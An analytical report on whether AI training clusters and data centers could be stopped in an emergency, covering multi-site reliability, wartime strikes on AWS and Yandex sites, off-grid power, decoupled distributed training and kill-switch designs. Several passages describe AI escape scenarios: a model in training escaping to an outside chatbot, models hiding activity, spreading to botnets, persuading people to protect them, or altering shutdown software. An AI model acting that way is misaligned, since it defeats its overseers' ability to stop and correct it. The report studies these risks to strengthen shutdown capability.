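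We can learn almost nothing from accident rates at single sites about whether ten sites could stop together. That depends on whether the order reaches every site, whether the staff there obey it, and whether the switches work. If each site independently has a 95 percent chance of stopping when told to, all ten stop only 60 percent of the time. To be 99 percent sure of stopping all ten, the operator needs each one to be 99.9 percent reliable. No company has published figures like these for its own sites, and the outage surveys don't contain them.

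If the goal is to halt a training run, it may not matter much if one site fails to stop. If each site has a 95 percent chance of stopping, the chance that at least nine of the ten stop is 91 percent. If the sites are equally large, the remaining one has a tenth of the chips, so a training run with 30 days left would need about 300 days there. People would have months to shut it down. But if the worry is that someone will use a finished model, one site is more than enough, because a single rack may be able to run it.

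An emergency shutdown also requires knowing where the sites are, which should be fairly easy for the largest ones. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments could find nearly all of them by satellite. The buildings are large and hot, and they need as much power as a small city, usually delivered by overhead transmission lines. According to the page, this method should work as long as training a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips.

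Smaller groups of chips are much harder to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ban on any unmonitored group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. The agreement is meant to stop AI progress everywhere for years, a much bigger task than stopping one run. Still, authorities who wanted a halt to last might have to watch for groups of about 16 chips as well as sites with 100,000, which would mean watching many more places.

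An emergency shutdown of one company's run also wouldn't stop other developers from building something similar. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The shutdown could still be well worth it, since six months is a long time to investigate a dangerous model.

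### What happened when several sites stopped at once

Accidents rarely stop several large sites in the same week, but wars have done so twice in 2026. Those two cases show what stays stopped and what moves to other sites.

In early March, Iranian drones hit several Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from firefighting caused more damage (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Six months later, Amazon's whole cloud region in Bahrain was still offline. In the Emirates, Amazon could not recover the data in one of its three availability zones, which are groups of data centers meant to fail independently.

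Amazon told customers that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). The zones therefore didn't fail independently, and customers whose only copies were in Bahrain lost their data even if they had stored it in several zones.

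The buildings stayed closed for months, yet most customers got their work running again in other regions. Haranas quotes Amazon as saying that these customers restored backups or copied whatever data they could still reach.

In October, Ukrainian drones struck three of the Russian internet company Yandex's six data centers. Two stopped completely, and the third lost several modules, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Yandex's services were still having problems on October 12, four days after the first strike. A few days earlier, the company had said it was "very difficult" to estimate when the equipment would work again (Meduza, *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out*, 2026).

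The damaged Yandex sites housed three supercomputers that the company uses partly to train AI models. Meduza describes the supercomputers' fate as uncertain. This is the closest thing to a real case of several AI training clusters going down together, but it isn't publicly known what happened to the models, whether a training run was in progress, or whether Yandex had copies of its checkpoints elsewhere.

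A large training run would be harder to move than the work of Amazon's customers, most of whom probably needed only a small share of another region's capacity. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with Amazon's cloud, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. A company that lost its main cluster might have to take chips away from paying customers or wait.

### Does stopping the run remove the danger?

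This depends mostly on where the weights are. The table compares four situations.

| Where the model is | What stopping one site achieves | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| In training at one site, with no outside copies | The model stops working and learning | Keep anyone from resuming the run |
| Finished, with the company running it at several sites | Little, because the other sites take over | Halt the model everywhere the company runs it |
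| Stolen or published | Nothing for the copies elsewhere | Find everyone who has the weights and enough chips |
| Spread over many hijacked computers | Very little | Trace and clean each computer, if that is possible at all |

The accidents are most relevant to the top row. They show that power and cooling failures can stop the chips, and a model can't act without running on chips somewhere. But even a model in training may act outside its site before people stop it. The model that escaped at OpenAI in September was still in training when it reached an outside chatbot. Stopping a model's cluster won't stop programs it has already started on other computers or take back passwords it has stolen.

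Barnett and colleagues make the same distinction. They consider a shutdown fairly simple only for AI systems confined to data centers. If a system has spread widely to personal computers and other devices, they are unsure that a shutdown is technically feasible at all.

The first job in that case would be to find the hardware. In Barnett and colleagues' optimistic scenario, the system has reached only a few data centers, and investigators can trace it through its internet addresses. In the pessimistic one, many copies run on home computers or on a botnet, a network of secretly hijacked computers. Finding them all could be "effectively impossible". To slow the spread, the researchers suggest that cloud providers, online banks and freelance job sites could check more carefully that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for an AI system to rent chips or earn money.

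An escaped AI could resemble a computer virus in that unplugging one machine would not remove it, but the largest models could not spread as easily today. A typical virus takes up a few megabytes, while the two-trillion-parameter model in Meta's paper takes up four terabytes. Downloading it over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take almost four days, and it would fill the entire memory of 250 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Splitting the model across them would make it extremely slow, because the laptops would have to exchange data over the internet for every token.

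A large model is therefore more likely to escape to another data center than to people's homes. This would make an emergency shutdown easier, since there are far fewer data centers than laptops. That advantage may not last, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from smaller models, and a smaller model could already be dangerous if it were good enough at hacking.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides catastrophic incidents into those where people could regain control at extremely high cost and those where they couldn't regain it at all. This distinction helps show why timing matters, since a delay of a few days could turn an easy shutdown into a ruinous or useless one. A model confined to one cluster belongs in neither group, because stopping it only leaves chips idle for a few days. After it has copied itself to a dozen data centers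 in several countries, people might still regain control, but only by shutting down a lot of unrelated computing too.

### Would people be willing to do it?

Owners and users may resist a shutdown even if everyone agrees on where the model is. The strikes on Yandex give some idea of what users would lose. Meduza reports that people with diabetes had trouble with services that monitor their blood sugar. One customer couldn't buy food because all their money was in a Yandex account, and people in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan couldn't order taxis.

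These people depended on ordinary cloud services, but as hospitals, banks and governments build AI models into their work, turning off a popular model could do similar harm. Some users may also treat a model as a friend or partner and campaign to keep it running. An official choosing between certain harm from a shutdown and a possible disaster without one could easily wait too long.

This is much less of a problem for a model still in training, because nobody outside the company uses it yet. For released models, developers could keep an older, safer model ready to take over. Users would then get somewhat worse service during an emergency instead of none, which would make it far easier to decide to stop the newer model.

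Dependence is one of several things that can make a system hard to unplug. A system might also become powerful faster than people can respond, hide what it is doing until it is too late, keep spare copies, spread to new machines or persuade people to protect it. The accident record contains plenty of evidence about spares and some about dependence, but none about software that hides or defends itself. It therefore can't show whether such a system would be easy to stop.

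### Could electricity regulation help?

Some people who work on AI safety think regulators should make more use of the power supply. Large AI sites need land, transformers and usually a grid connection, all of which are harder to hide or move than software. A utility or regulator could therefore set conditions that a site must meet before it is connected. For example, the owner might have to disclose who uses the chips, which other services share the building and how staff would shut the site down. An outside inspector could check that the shutdown procedure works, including the step that turns off the generators.

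The Canadian province of Quebec offers a partial precedent. Its public utility, Hydro-Québec, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining. It can make these customers cut their demand to 5 percent of their recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. So a utility can already treat a customer differently because of what its computers do, though Hydro-Québec does this to save power, not to prevent a disaster.

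This approach is attractive mainly because it fails in different ways from software. A model that had taken over the job scheduler would still need electricity. To keep the power on, it would have to get past the company's own computers and also fool or persuade people at a utility.

Supporters of emergency shutdown admit that it has serious limits. Companies can get around a shutdown by building their own power plants, splitting the work over several sites or moving to another country. Cutting the power is also crude, and could take a hospital's records offline along with the model. Grid operators aren't qualified to judge whether a model is dangerous, so someone else would have to. And a government could use the same powers to censor or punish companies it dislikes.

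The disclosure requirement seems the most useful part, even if nobody ever cuts the power. In an emergency, officials could lose hours finding out what else a building runs and whom to call. A form filled in before the site opened would save that time and cost the owner very little.

### Could rival countries disable each other's AI projects?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). As Barnett and colleagues summarize it, countries would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to produce a destabilizing AI. They would also try to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue groups.

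The fragility of data centers seems to support this idea. If a loose wire or a hot day can stop a site, a determined government surely can too, as the strikes in 2026 showed. Sabotage could also deter a government without ending its project for good. If every attempt to race ahead brought months of delay, the government might decide that racing wasn't worth it.

But even if data centers are fragile, the plan works only if a country notices the dangerous project in time, judges correctly how close it is to success, and causes a longer delay than the rival needs to resume from a checkpoint somewhere else. Amazon's customers moved most of their work even though a whole region went offline, and a government that expected sabotage would presumably store copies of its weights in many places. Outages at ordinary data centers, whose owners weren't preparing for an attack, are poor evidence of how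 well a protected military project would survive.

Published assessments give further reasons to doubt that an emergency shutdown would work. Barnett and colleagues compared five plans for restricting AI, including this one, and concluded that all of them need substantial control over AI chips. Most also rely on technology that is far from ready. Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, left strikes on power or computing infrastructure out of *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) because they seemed hard to carry out worldwide. That analysis considered an AI that had already spread around the world, so the objection is weaker for strikes on a project at a few known sites.

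Sabotage could also start a war, because the target may not be able to tell whether an attack on its data centers is meant to stop one AI project or to prepare for an invasion. A negotiated halt with inspections, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, avoids this problem, but they say the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

### What is left if a model has spread everywhere?

Vermeer examines three last resorts that the United States might try alone against a rogue AI spread across the world. None looks reliable, and two would do enormous damage to people.

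One option is to set off nuclear weapons in space, sending out electromagnetic pulses that might destroy electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Even then, the walls of a large data center might protect the computers inside. The power grid would probably suffer more, and people depend on it at least as much as the AI does. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

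Shutting down the internet would at best contain the AI without removing it. The internet has no central switch, and it has so many alternative routes that Vermeer considers it impossible to shut it all down physically quickly enough to help. Even a partial shutdown would disrupt banking, public safety and the communications people would need to coordinate their response.

The third option is to release other AI programs that find and destroy the rogue one or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other options, partly because these programs could use whole data centers while the rogue AI would be limited to machines it could hijack. But such programs are still speculative, and one capable enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape human control.

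When the targets are known and the problem isn't global, Vermeer expects that cutting power to a group of data centers or a region would do less harm and probably work better. Ordinary shutdown methods are therefore most valuable early, while a dangerous model is still in a few known places.

Vermeer also points out that countries would have better options if they planned together before a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Future exercises could usefully include a real data center operator that receives a shutdown order and shows, in a hall it can spare, how long the chips take to stop.

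## Is compute becoming harder to interrupt?

AI computing is becoming harder for outsiders to interrupt, but there is no good evidence that accidents stop it less often. More AI sites now have their own power plants, which a utility can't turn off, and companies are learning to train one model at several distant sites. But a new on-site plant can be less reliable than the grid, and one failure at a giant site stops more chips than it used to. Operators can still switch off their own sites, though a training run spread over several sites has more switches to turn off.

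### Power plants at the data center

At the end of 2025, every major AI cluster except xAI's ran on grid power, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. By mid-2026, four US data centers were running about 2,000 megawatts of their own gas-fired generation. Thomas tracked these and other projects through permits, company filings and satellite images in *Bypassing the Grid*. The table adds the plant that Amazon confirmed in August (Thomas 2026, *Scoop*).

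| Site | User | On-site generation | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 and 2, near Memphis | xAI | 1,498 MW | Running |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 360 MW | Running |
| Sterling, Virginia | Vantage | 132 MW | Running |
| New Albany, Ohio | Meta | 400 MW | Under construction |
| Bowling Green, Ohio | Meta | 350 MW | Due in summer 2027 |
| Stargate Frontier, Texas | OpenAI | 2,580 MW | Data center under construction |
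| Pecos County, Texas | Amazon | Up to 7,650 MW | Planned |

The total is growing quickly. In October, Thomas reported in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026) that running capacity had nearly doubled since June. A month later, Thomas's company Cleanview counted 4,900 megawatts running and 15,800 under construction, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). The construction figure probably uses a broader definition than the June figure. Thomas's June table had about 1,100 megawatts under construction, and the fourfold increase Thomas reported in October would bring that to only 4,400.

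These figures include spare generators and power used for cooling, so they are higher than the power supplied to computers. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) forecasts that on-site plants will power about 3,000 megawatts of computing hardware in the United States by the end of 2026.

Developers have announced more than 115,000 megawatts, over twice California's peak demand, but much of it may never be built. Fermi America describes its giant Texas project as under construction, but Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that satellite images showed no noticeable work for months because the project had no tenant. Cleanview expects 5,000 to 13,000 megawatts to be running by the end of 2027.

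Longer-term forecasts differ just as much. SemiAnalysis expects on-site plants to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028. *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026) cites a lower estimate from the energy research firm Enverus of about 36 percent of the capacity added from 2026 to 2030. Even the lower estimate would be a large change from 2025.

Developers build these plants mainly to save time. Connecting a data center to the grid can take up to seven years in parts of Virginia, according to Thomas. Some states make on-site plants easier to build. Ohio, for example, approves them within 45 days and requires no public hearing.

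PJM has proposed cutting off some new data centers first in a shortage. Sites that bring their own power would be exempt, which would give operators another reason to do so. Tom's Hardware reported that PJM expects roughly 70,000 megawatts of new large load by 2038 and that its last two auctions failed to secure enough generation. Shortages could therefore be common enough for the exemption to matter.

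Many owners still want a grid connection eventually. Amazon's Texas site will open without one, but the company designed it to connect later. The on-site plant can then become the backup, which would give the site two independent supplies and make it much harder to interrupt than it is today.

### Are these plants more reliable than the grid?

Compute probably won't become harder to interrupt at first. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects that plan for 99 to 99.9 percent availability before they connect to the grid and a tenth of that downtime afterward. Their firm measured the average availability of the US grid at about 99.93 percent, or six hours of downtime a year, compared with about 88 hours for a site at 99 percent.

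A small data center in Nevada, run by Crusoe and Redwood Materials on solar panels and used car batteries, was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months. It was down for about 41 hours, even though it had the grid as backup. This 12-megawatt solar project is weak evidence about gigawatt gas plants, but there are no comparable public figures for those plants.

A small power system is also harder to keep stable. Suppose an off-grid site has 1,000 megawatts of generators, and their rotors store as much energy as the generators produce in four seconds. If 500 megawatts of computing load stops at once, the formula from the Virginia example gives an initial frequency rise of

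60 × 500 ÷ (2 × 4,000) = 3.75 hertz per second.

The frequency would pass 61.2 hertz in about a third of a second, compared with 17 seconds for the much larger loss of load on the eastern grid. Training loads do swing this abruptly, so an off-grid site needs equipment that responds faster than an engine can.

Batteries are the usual solution to sudden swings in a data center's load. xAI had installed 324 megawatts of them at Colossus by May 2025, after the site's load had jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Liberty Energy, which builds gas plants, told investors that its data center clients install about half as much battery power as gas power on average. Grid-connected sites are adding batteries too. Michigan regulators approved nearly 1,400 megawatts of storage contracts to help power an Oracle data center, according to S&P Global (2026).

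Using many small engines also improves reliability. Stargate Frontier is due to have 620, so losing one would remove less than 0.2 percent of the supply. A single 400-megawatt turbine would be more efficient, but its failure could stop a whole site. But the small engines all depend on gas. Holbrook and colleagues note that one pipeline typically isn't enough, and that a robust site may need a second feed, stored fuel or engines that can burn something else.

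### What is making sites more fragile

AI developers need power equipment so urgently that some buy it from companies with little experience of supplying data centers. Crusoe ordered 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator. Crusoe also plans to use old Boeing 747 engines at a site for Google. Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. More suppliers make a shortage less likely, but a new design can have undiscovered faults. Donnellan and colleagues reported that substitute parts may already have contributed to several data center failures.

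The companies running the plants may be inexperienced too. Donnellan and colleagues consider the risks of owner-run power plants unclear because so few have operated for long. They also say that selling power back to the grid, or cutting demand when the grid is short of power, may add risks.

Denser racks increase the effect a single fault can have. A row at Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta can draw 1,360 kilowatts, enough for nearly ten racks or about 700 chips. The same power would supply about 270 racks at the 5 kilowatts per rack common in ordinary data centers.

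Similarly, as single sites grow, each failure stops a larger share of the world's AI computing, though a gigawatt campus doesn't necessarily fail more often than a small one.

The grid is also under more strain. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that in the worst case of a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator, PJM would lack enough power on more than 13 days a year by 2030, over a hundred times what its planning standard allows. A data center with working generators could keep computing on those days, but each switch to backup could fail. If the backup sequence works 97 times out of 100, as in the earlier example, a site that switches to backup 13 times a year has about a 33 percent chance of at least one failure.

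The evidence doesn't show whether the average AI site is becoming more or less likely to fail. The improvements depend on money and experience, and companies are spending heavily to make up for a lack of time.

### How much reliability would an owner buy?

Microsoft agreed to pay $17.4 billion over five years for 300 megawatts of AI computing at a site in New Jersey, according to Thomas. That is $11.6 million per megawatt per year. At this price, a gigawatt of idle chips costs about $1.3 million an hour.

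Serving users can be worth much more. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of chips can bring in $100 billion a year, or about $11.4 million an hour, when a developer sells access to its model. The figure from Microsoft's contract is lower because it is the price of using the chips, not what an AI company might earn by running a model on them.

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing. If 20 percent more generating equipment costs another $1 billion, and financing and upkeep come to 10 percent of that a year, the extra equipment costs $100 million a year. The table compares this cost with the downtime the equipment might prevent.

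| Improvement in availability | Hours saved per year | Value at the rental price | Value when serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 99.9% | 79 | $104 million | $900 million |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | 7.9 | $10 million | $90 million |

An owner who only trains models would roughly break even on the first improvement and should skip the second. An owner who serves users should certainly buy the first and might buy the second. The 20 percent figure is an assumption, and restarts make each outage last longer than the power failure. But even if restarts tripled the value of every hour saved, the second improvement still wouldn't pay for itself for an owner who only trains models.

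An hour of training downtime costs so little because training runs save checkpoints. Without them, a power failure 60 days into a run would destroy 1,440 hours of work, worth about $1.9 billion at the rental price. With a checkpoint every 33 minutes, as in Meta's run, the failure destroys about 17 minutes of work on average, worth less than $400,000. The owner also pays for the time the chips are off, but the run is delayed rather than restarted from the beginning.

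There is no equivalent for someone waiting for a chatbot to reply. Replying six hours later doesn't undo the outage, and the customer may have switched to a competitor by then. A company can limit the damage by sending requests to another site, but only if that site has spare chips.

This should make training sites less redundant than sites that serve users, but analysts disagree about whether that is happening. Donnellan and colleagues see a trend away from designs like those of cryptocurrency mines and toward Tier III. Holbrook and colleagues, whose firm tracks more than 30 data center designs, see "clear trends towards lower redundancy".

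Both groups could be right if they are comparing new AI sites with different kinds of facilities. A new training site may have more spare equipment than a cryptocurrency mine but less than a bank's data center. Neither group has published a list of sites that would settle the question.

I would expect redundancy at AI sites to rise for another reason, which is that fewer sites only train.

Microsoft designed Fairwater to switch between several kinds of AI work, and reinforcement learning already mixes training with running the model. An owner who may serve users from the same chips next year has a reason to pay for more uptime now.

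### How training works across distant sites

The Wisconsin and Atlanta sites that Microsoft has linked for joint training are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Light in a glass fiber covers that distance in about 6 milliseconds, which is negligible next to a 20-second training step, so the harder problem is moving enough data.

Training a two-trillion-parameter model synchronously across several sites requires each site to send about four terabytes of gradients after every step. Sending them within a 20-second step takes a connection of about 1,600 gigabits per second. Microsoft, which added over 120,000 miles of fiber in one year, can build such links, but most companies can't.

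The alternative is to exchange updates less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and after 100 steps one site has moved it to 0.90 and another to 0.96. The average change is −0.07, so in the simplest version both sites set the weight to 0.93 and continue training. The actual method also uses momentum, which pushes a weight further if it moved in the same direction in earlier rounds.

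Exchanging updates every 100 steps cuts the average traffic by a factor of 100. In the example above, 1,600 gigabits per second becomes 16. A later version also spreads out the traffic by sending the model in fragments at different times.

Both versions still make every site wait for the slowest. Google removed this limit in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), which works as follows:

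1. Each site trains its own copy without waiting for the others, and regularly reports its progress to a central program called the syncer.
2. Once a minimum number of sites have reported, the syncer collects one fragment of the model from each. It may first wait briefly for late sites if there is time to spare.
3. The syncer combines the changes, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data.
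4. It sends the new fragment back, and each site swaps it in while continuing to train.

If a site fails, the others go on, and the failed site picks up the latest fragments when it returns.

The largest model that Google has publicly reported training this way between distant sites had 12 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2026) trained it across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At those speeds, sending one set of gradients takes 38 to 96 seconds, so exchanging gradients after every step would have been very slow. The method needs 0.84 gigabits per second across eight data centers instead of 198, according to NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training*.

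The loss in quality seems small. The Daily Pac (2026) reports that in Google's tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for ordinary training. Google reports that the chips compute as efficiently as before. But these experiments used roughly a thousand chips, and a model with two trillion parameters would be more than 160 times as large as the models tested. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centers, but synchronously.

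The published gains in reliability come from simulations. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, eight independent groups spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a single group that could drop failed parts and 27 percent for one that couldn't. But the simulation assumed that each chip fails once a year. In Meta's recent run, chips interrupted training at a rate of only about once per chip every nine and a half years. At that rate, a company would need more than 11 million chips to see failures as often as in the simulation.

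Decoupled training may therefore protect a run more from losing a whole site than from ordinary chip failures today. It also lets a company combine sites that are each too small to train the model alone.

Researchers are trying to make training sites even less dependent on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exchange among all sites with partial exchanges that keep their copies of the model similar enough. Its intended users include separate organizations with slow connections. If this worked for very large models, a training run might have no single owner who could stop it, but the largest AI companies have little reason to train that way.

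### Data centers in orbit

There is still far less computing hardware in orbit than in a training cluster. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip. Google announced the same month that it planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. A satellite doesn't draw power from a utility, and nobody can walk up to it and open a breaker, so a shutdown would depend on a radio command. For now, orbital computing has no practical effect on anyone's ability to stop a large training run.

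### What this means for an emergency shutdown

A utility can't cut off power to a site that runs on its own power plant. This removes one way to stop the site, but a limited one, because a site with working backup generators could already keep computing after a utility disconnected it. On-site power is a bigger problem for the proposal to set safety conditions on grid connections, since those conditions wouldn't apply to a site that never connects. They could still apply to the many sites that plan to connect later.

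Governments would have other legal powers over an off-grid site. A gas plant needs an air permit and often a pipeline, and New Mexico has held up one of OpenAI's planned sites over both. But these procedures take months and deal with pollution and land, so they are of little use in an emergency.

Officials would have one less reason to hesitate before shutting down an off-grid site, because an abrupt stop can't destabilize the public grid. It can still damage the site's own generators.

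Large batteries can make a shutdown slower if staff forget about them. Meta's Bowling Green site is due to have batteries that can supply 339 megawatts for two hours, while those at Google's London site lasted about five minutes. Turning off the gas plant at Bowling Green might therefore leave most of the computers running for another two hours.

On-site power can also involve another company, such as VoltaGrid, that owns and runs the generators and promises the data center a certain amount of uptime. The contract should let the data center order an emergency stop without a dispute over who pays for the downtime.

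Training at several sites makes a bigger difference. Suppose a run uses four sites, and each has a 95 percent chance of stopping on command. In a synchronous run, stopping any one site stalls the others until someone restarts the job without it, so a temporary stall is almost certain. In a decoupled run, the others keep training, so the whole run stops only if all four sites do, which has an 81 percent chance.

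Stopping the syncer wouldn't be enough either. In Google's published algorithm, the sites never wait for it, and they finish only when it signals that the run has reached its last step. If the syncer stopped communicating, each site would apparently go on training its own copy of the model until someone stopped it, although the copies would drift apart.

Better ride-through makes a brief disturbance less likely to stop a training run. It doesn't affect a halt order or a switch on site, so emergency shutdown is no reason to keep sites fragile.

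### Keeping a way to shut down

A site can be both very reliable and easy to stop. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover part of what is needed. The Texas law on disconnecting large sites also covers part of it, but the equipment it requires cuts only the grid supply.

The most dependable place for an emergency breaker is between the chips and all their power sources. There, it works whether the power comes from the grid, a gas plant or a battery, and it still works if another source is added. The pumps should be on a separate circuit so that coolant keeps flowing while the chips cool down. An emergency switch for a single room already works much like this, but a large campus also needs a way to trigger the switches in all its rooms together.

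The training software for a run spread over several sites could require regular permission to continue, much as OpenAI's inference software needs permission from Control Room. If each site stopped after an hour without permission, an operator could end the run by withholding permission, even if one site had lost contact. This wouldn't work against a model that could alter the software, so the sites would still need their breakers.

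The drawback is that a fault in the permission system could stop every site at once. If one such fault a year idled four one-gigawatt sites for two hours, the lost computing time would cost about $11 million at the rental price, a small fraction of the roughly $46 billion a year that the four sites would cost to rent.

Decoupled training also makes shutdown drills cheaper. An operator can cut the power to one site, time how long the chips take to stop, and then restart the site, while the other sites continue the run. A one-hour test at a gigawatt site would cost about $1.3 million in idle chips, plus the time to restart them. Operators could start with a single hall, which would cost much less.

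## How long could a cluster run without people?

Nobody has tested how long a large AI cluster would run without people. Estimates from repair records suggest that most of its servers would still work after a year, but that failures in their shared power and cooling equipment could stop the site within months.

If clusters need constant repair, an owner or a government could shut one down slowly by withdrawing staff and spare parts. In that case, an AI system that pushed its human operators aside would also eventually lose its hardware, unless it found someone or something else to do their work.

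### What people do at a site

The table lists the main jobs at a gigawatt site with about 64,000 servers of eight chips each. The figures for servers and links are scaled from IBM and Alibaba failure rates to a site of that size, assuming one network link per chip. The other intervals are typical engineering practice.

| Job | How often | What happens if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing crashed servers | About 40 a day | The site gradually loses chips |
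| Fixing links between servers and switches | About 10 a day | Servers drop out or slow down the job |
| Testing coolant and changing filters | Every few weeks or months | Corrosion and debris clog the cold plates |
| Testing backup generators | Monthly | They may not start when the grid fails |
| Servicing gas engines that run all the time | Several times a year | The engines wear out or shut down |
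| Resetting tripped breakers and stuck controllers | Irregularly | Part or all of the site stays off |

AI companies rarely publish how many people do this work, but we can make a rough estimate from a model of a data center in orbit maintained by robots. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, calculates that each megawatt would need 560 to 700 hours of robot work a year. At that rate, a gigawatt site would need the equivalent of 310 to 390 full-time workers. The true number could be quite different, because a building on the ground has no radiators or solar panels in space to maintain, and people may work faster than robots.

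Only about a sixth of the operations in Turyshev's model deal with failed or worn-out parts. The rest are planned replacements, which a site could skip for a while, so a few dozen technicians might keep up with the failures. But a site also needs electricians and cooling engineers at all hours, and it takes about five people to fill one post around the clock.

Even short absences cause delays. In the 504-GPU cluster described in *From Detection to Recovery*, manual recovery sometimes took as long as 53 hours because the failure came at night or on a weekend. In another case, staff replaced hardware but nobody renewed the GPU licenses, so the servers couldn't rejoin the cluster and automatic restarts failed for hours. Operators still have trouble recruiting and keeping workers, according to Uptime Institute (2026), so staff shortages could cause similar delays even if nobody plans a shutdown.

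### How quickly the servers would fail

The best-known failure rate comes from IBM's Vela cluster, which dates from 2022. On average, about 2 percent of its servers crashed each month over two years, with 5 percent in the worst case, according to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024). If 2 percent fail each month and nobody repairs or restarts them, the share left after a year is

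0.98¹² ≈ 78 percent.

At 5 percent a month, 54 percent would be left, but that assumes every month is as bad as IBM's worst.

The table compares this with newer clusters. It treats every failure it counts as permanent.

| Cluster | Failures per month | Servers left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, average | 2% | 78% |
| BlueLM, 2025 | 3% | 69% |
| IBM, worst case | 5% | 54% |
| Meta, 2026 | 5% | 52% |
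| Lablup, 2025 | 6% | 48% |

None of the newer rates measures exactly what we want to know. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) gives a failure rate of 0.1 percent a day, down from 2 percent, but doesn't say whether it counts servers or chips. The Meta figure uses the 78 percent of interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues attribute to hardware, and many of the affected servers probably worked again after a reset. The Lablup cluster had 17 failures among 63 servers in 55 days. Nvidia recommends fixing ten of them with a reset, reboot or restart, so the table counts only the other seven.

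Software can do most resets without anyone on site. If restarts fixed the same share of interruptions in Meta's run as in the two studies Kim and colleagues cite, between 52 and 80 percent of the servers would still be in use after a year. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which covers an older and a newer type of chip, reports that when a reset fails, the server stays out of use until someone replaces the GPU.

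Assuming a constant failure rate probably overstates the losses, because some servers fail much more often than others. In the Lablup cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a large job. Once the worst servers have failed, the failure rate should drop, though aging would eventually raise it again.

Repairs also depend on people outside the site. IBM's staff could replace faulty memory themselves, but when a GPU board broke, the vendor usually had to fix or replace the system. *SIGMA* similarly reports that outside servicing schedules were the main limit on repair times. A vendor that stopped sending parts and technicians would therefore weaken a cluster even if its own staff stayed.

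Withdrawing repair staff is a poor way to stop a training run that is already under way, though, because the effect would be slow. IBM keeps about 10 percent of its servers as spares, which would last about five months if 2 percent of servers failed each month and two months if 5 percent did. If software could rearrange the work around dead servers without losing time, a 100-day run that started with no spares would take 103 days at the lower rate and 110 at the higher one.

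Some faults do more harm than these numbers suggest. On IBM's cluster, one server with a faulty power card reduced the power to its GPUs, and a job on 768 GPUs slowed down almost threefold until staff found the server. An unattended cluster would need software that reliably finds and removes such servers.

### Why power and cooling would probably fail first

Servers fail one at a time, but a failed pump, switch or fuel supply can stop thousands of them at once. Spare equipment normally prevents this, but only because people fix the first failure before a second one happens.

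Suppose a hall has five cooling pumps and needs four of them. Each pump fails once every five years on average, so the hall has about one pump failure a year. If staff repair the failed pump within a day, the chance that another fails in the meantime is about 0.2 percent, and the hall loses its cooling about once in 450 years. If nobody repairs anything, the hall loses its cooling after a little over two years on average.

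A large site has many such sets of equipment. If it has 20 and needs all of them, there is an even chance that at least one will fall short within about four months. At IBM's average failure rate, about 92 percent of the servers would still be working then.

The pump numbers are made up, so the four-month figure is only an illustration. Software could keep the hall going by running only as many chips as the three remaining pumps can cool. But the example leaves out common-cause failures and equipment without a spare, which could stop the site much sooner. Real outages suggest that shared equipment is the weak point. In the Dutch outage, the pumps still worked, but staff had to switch them to manual control.

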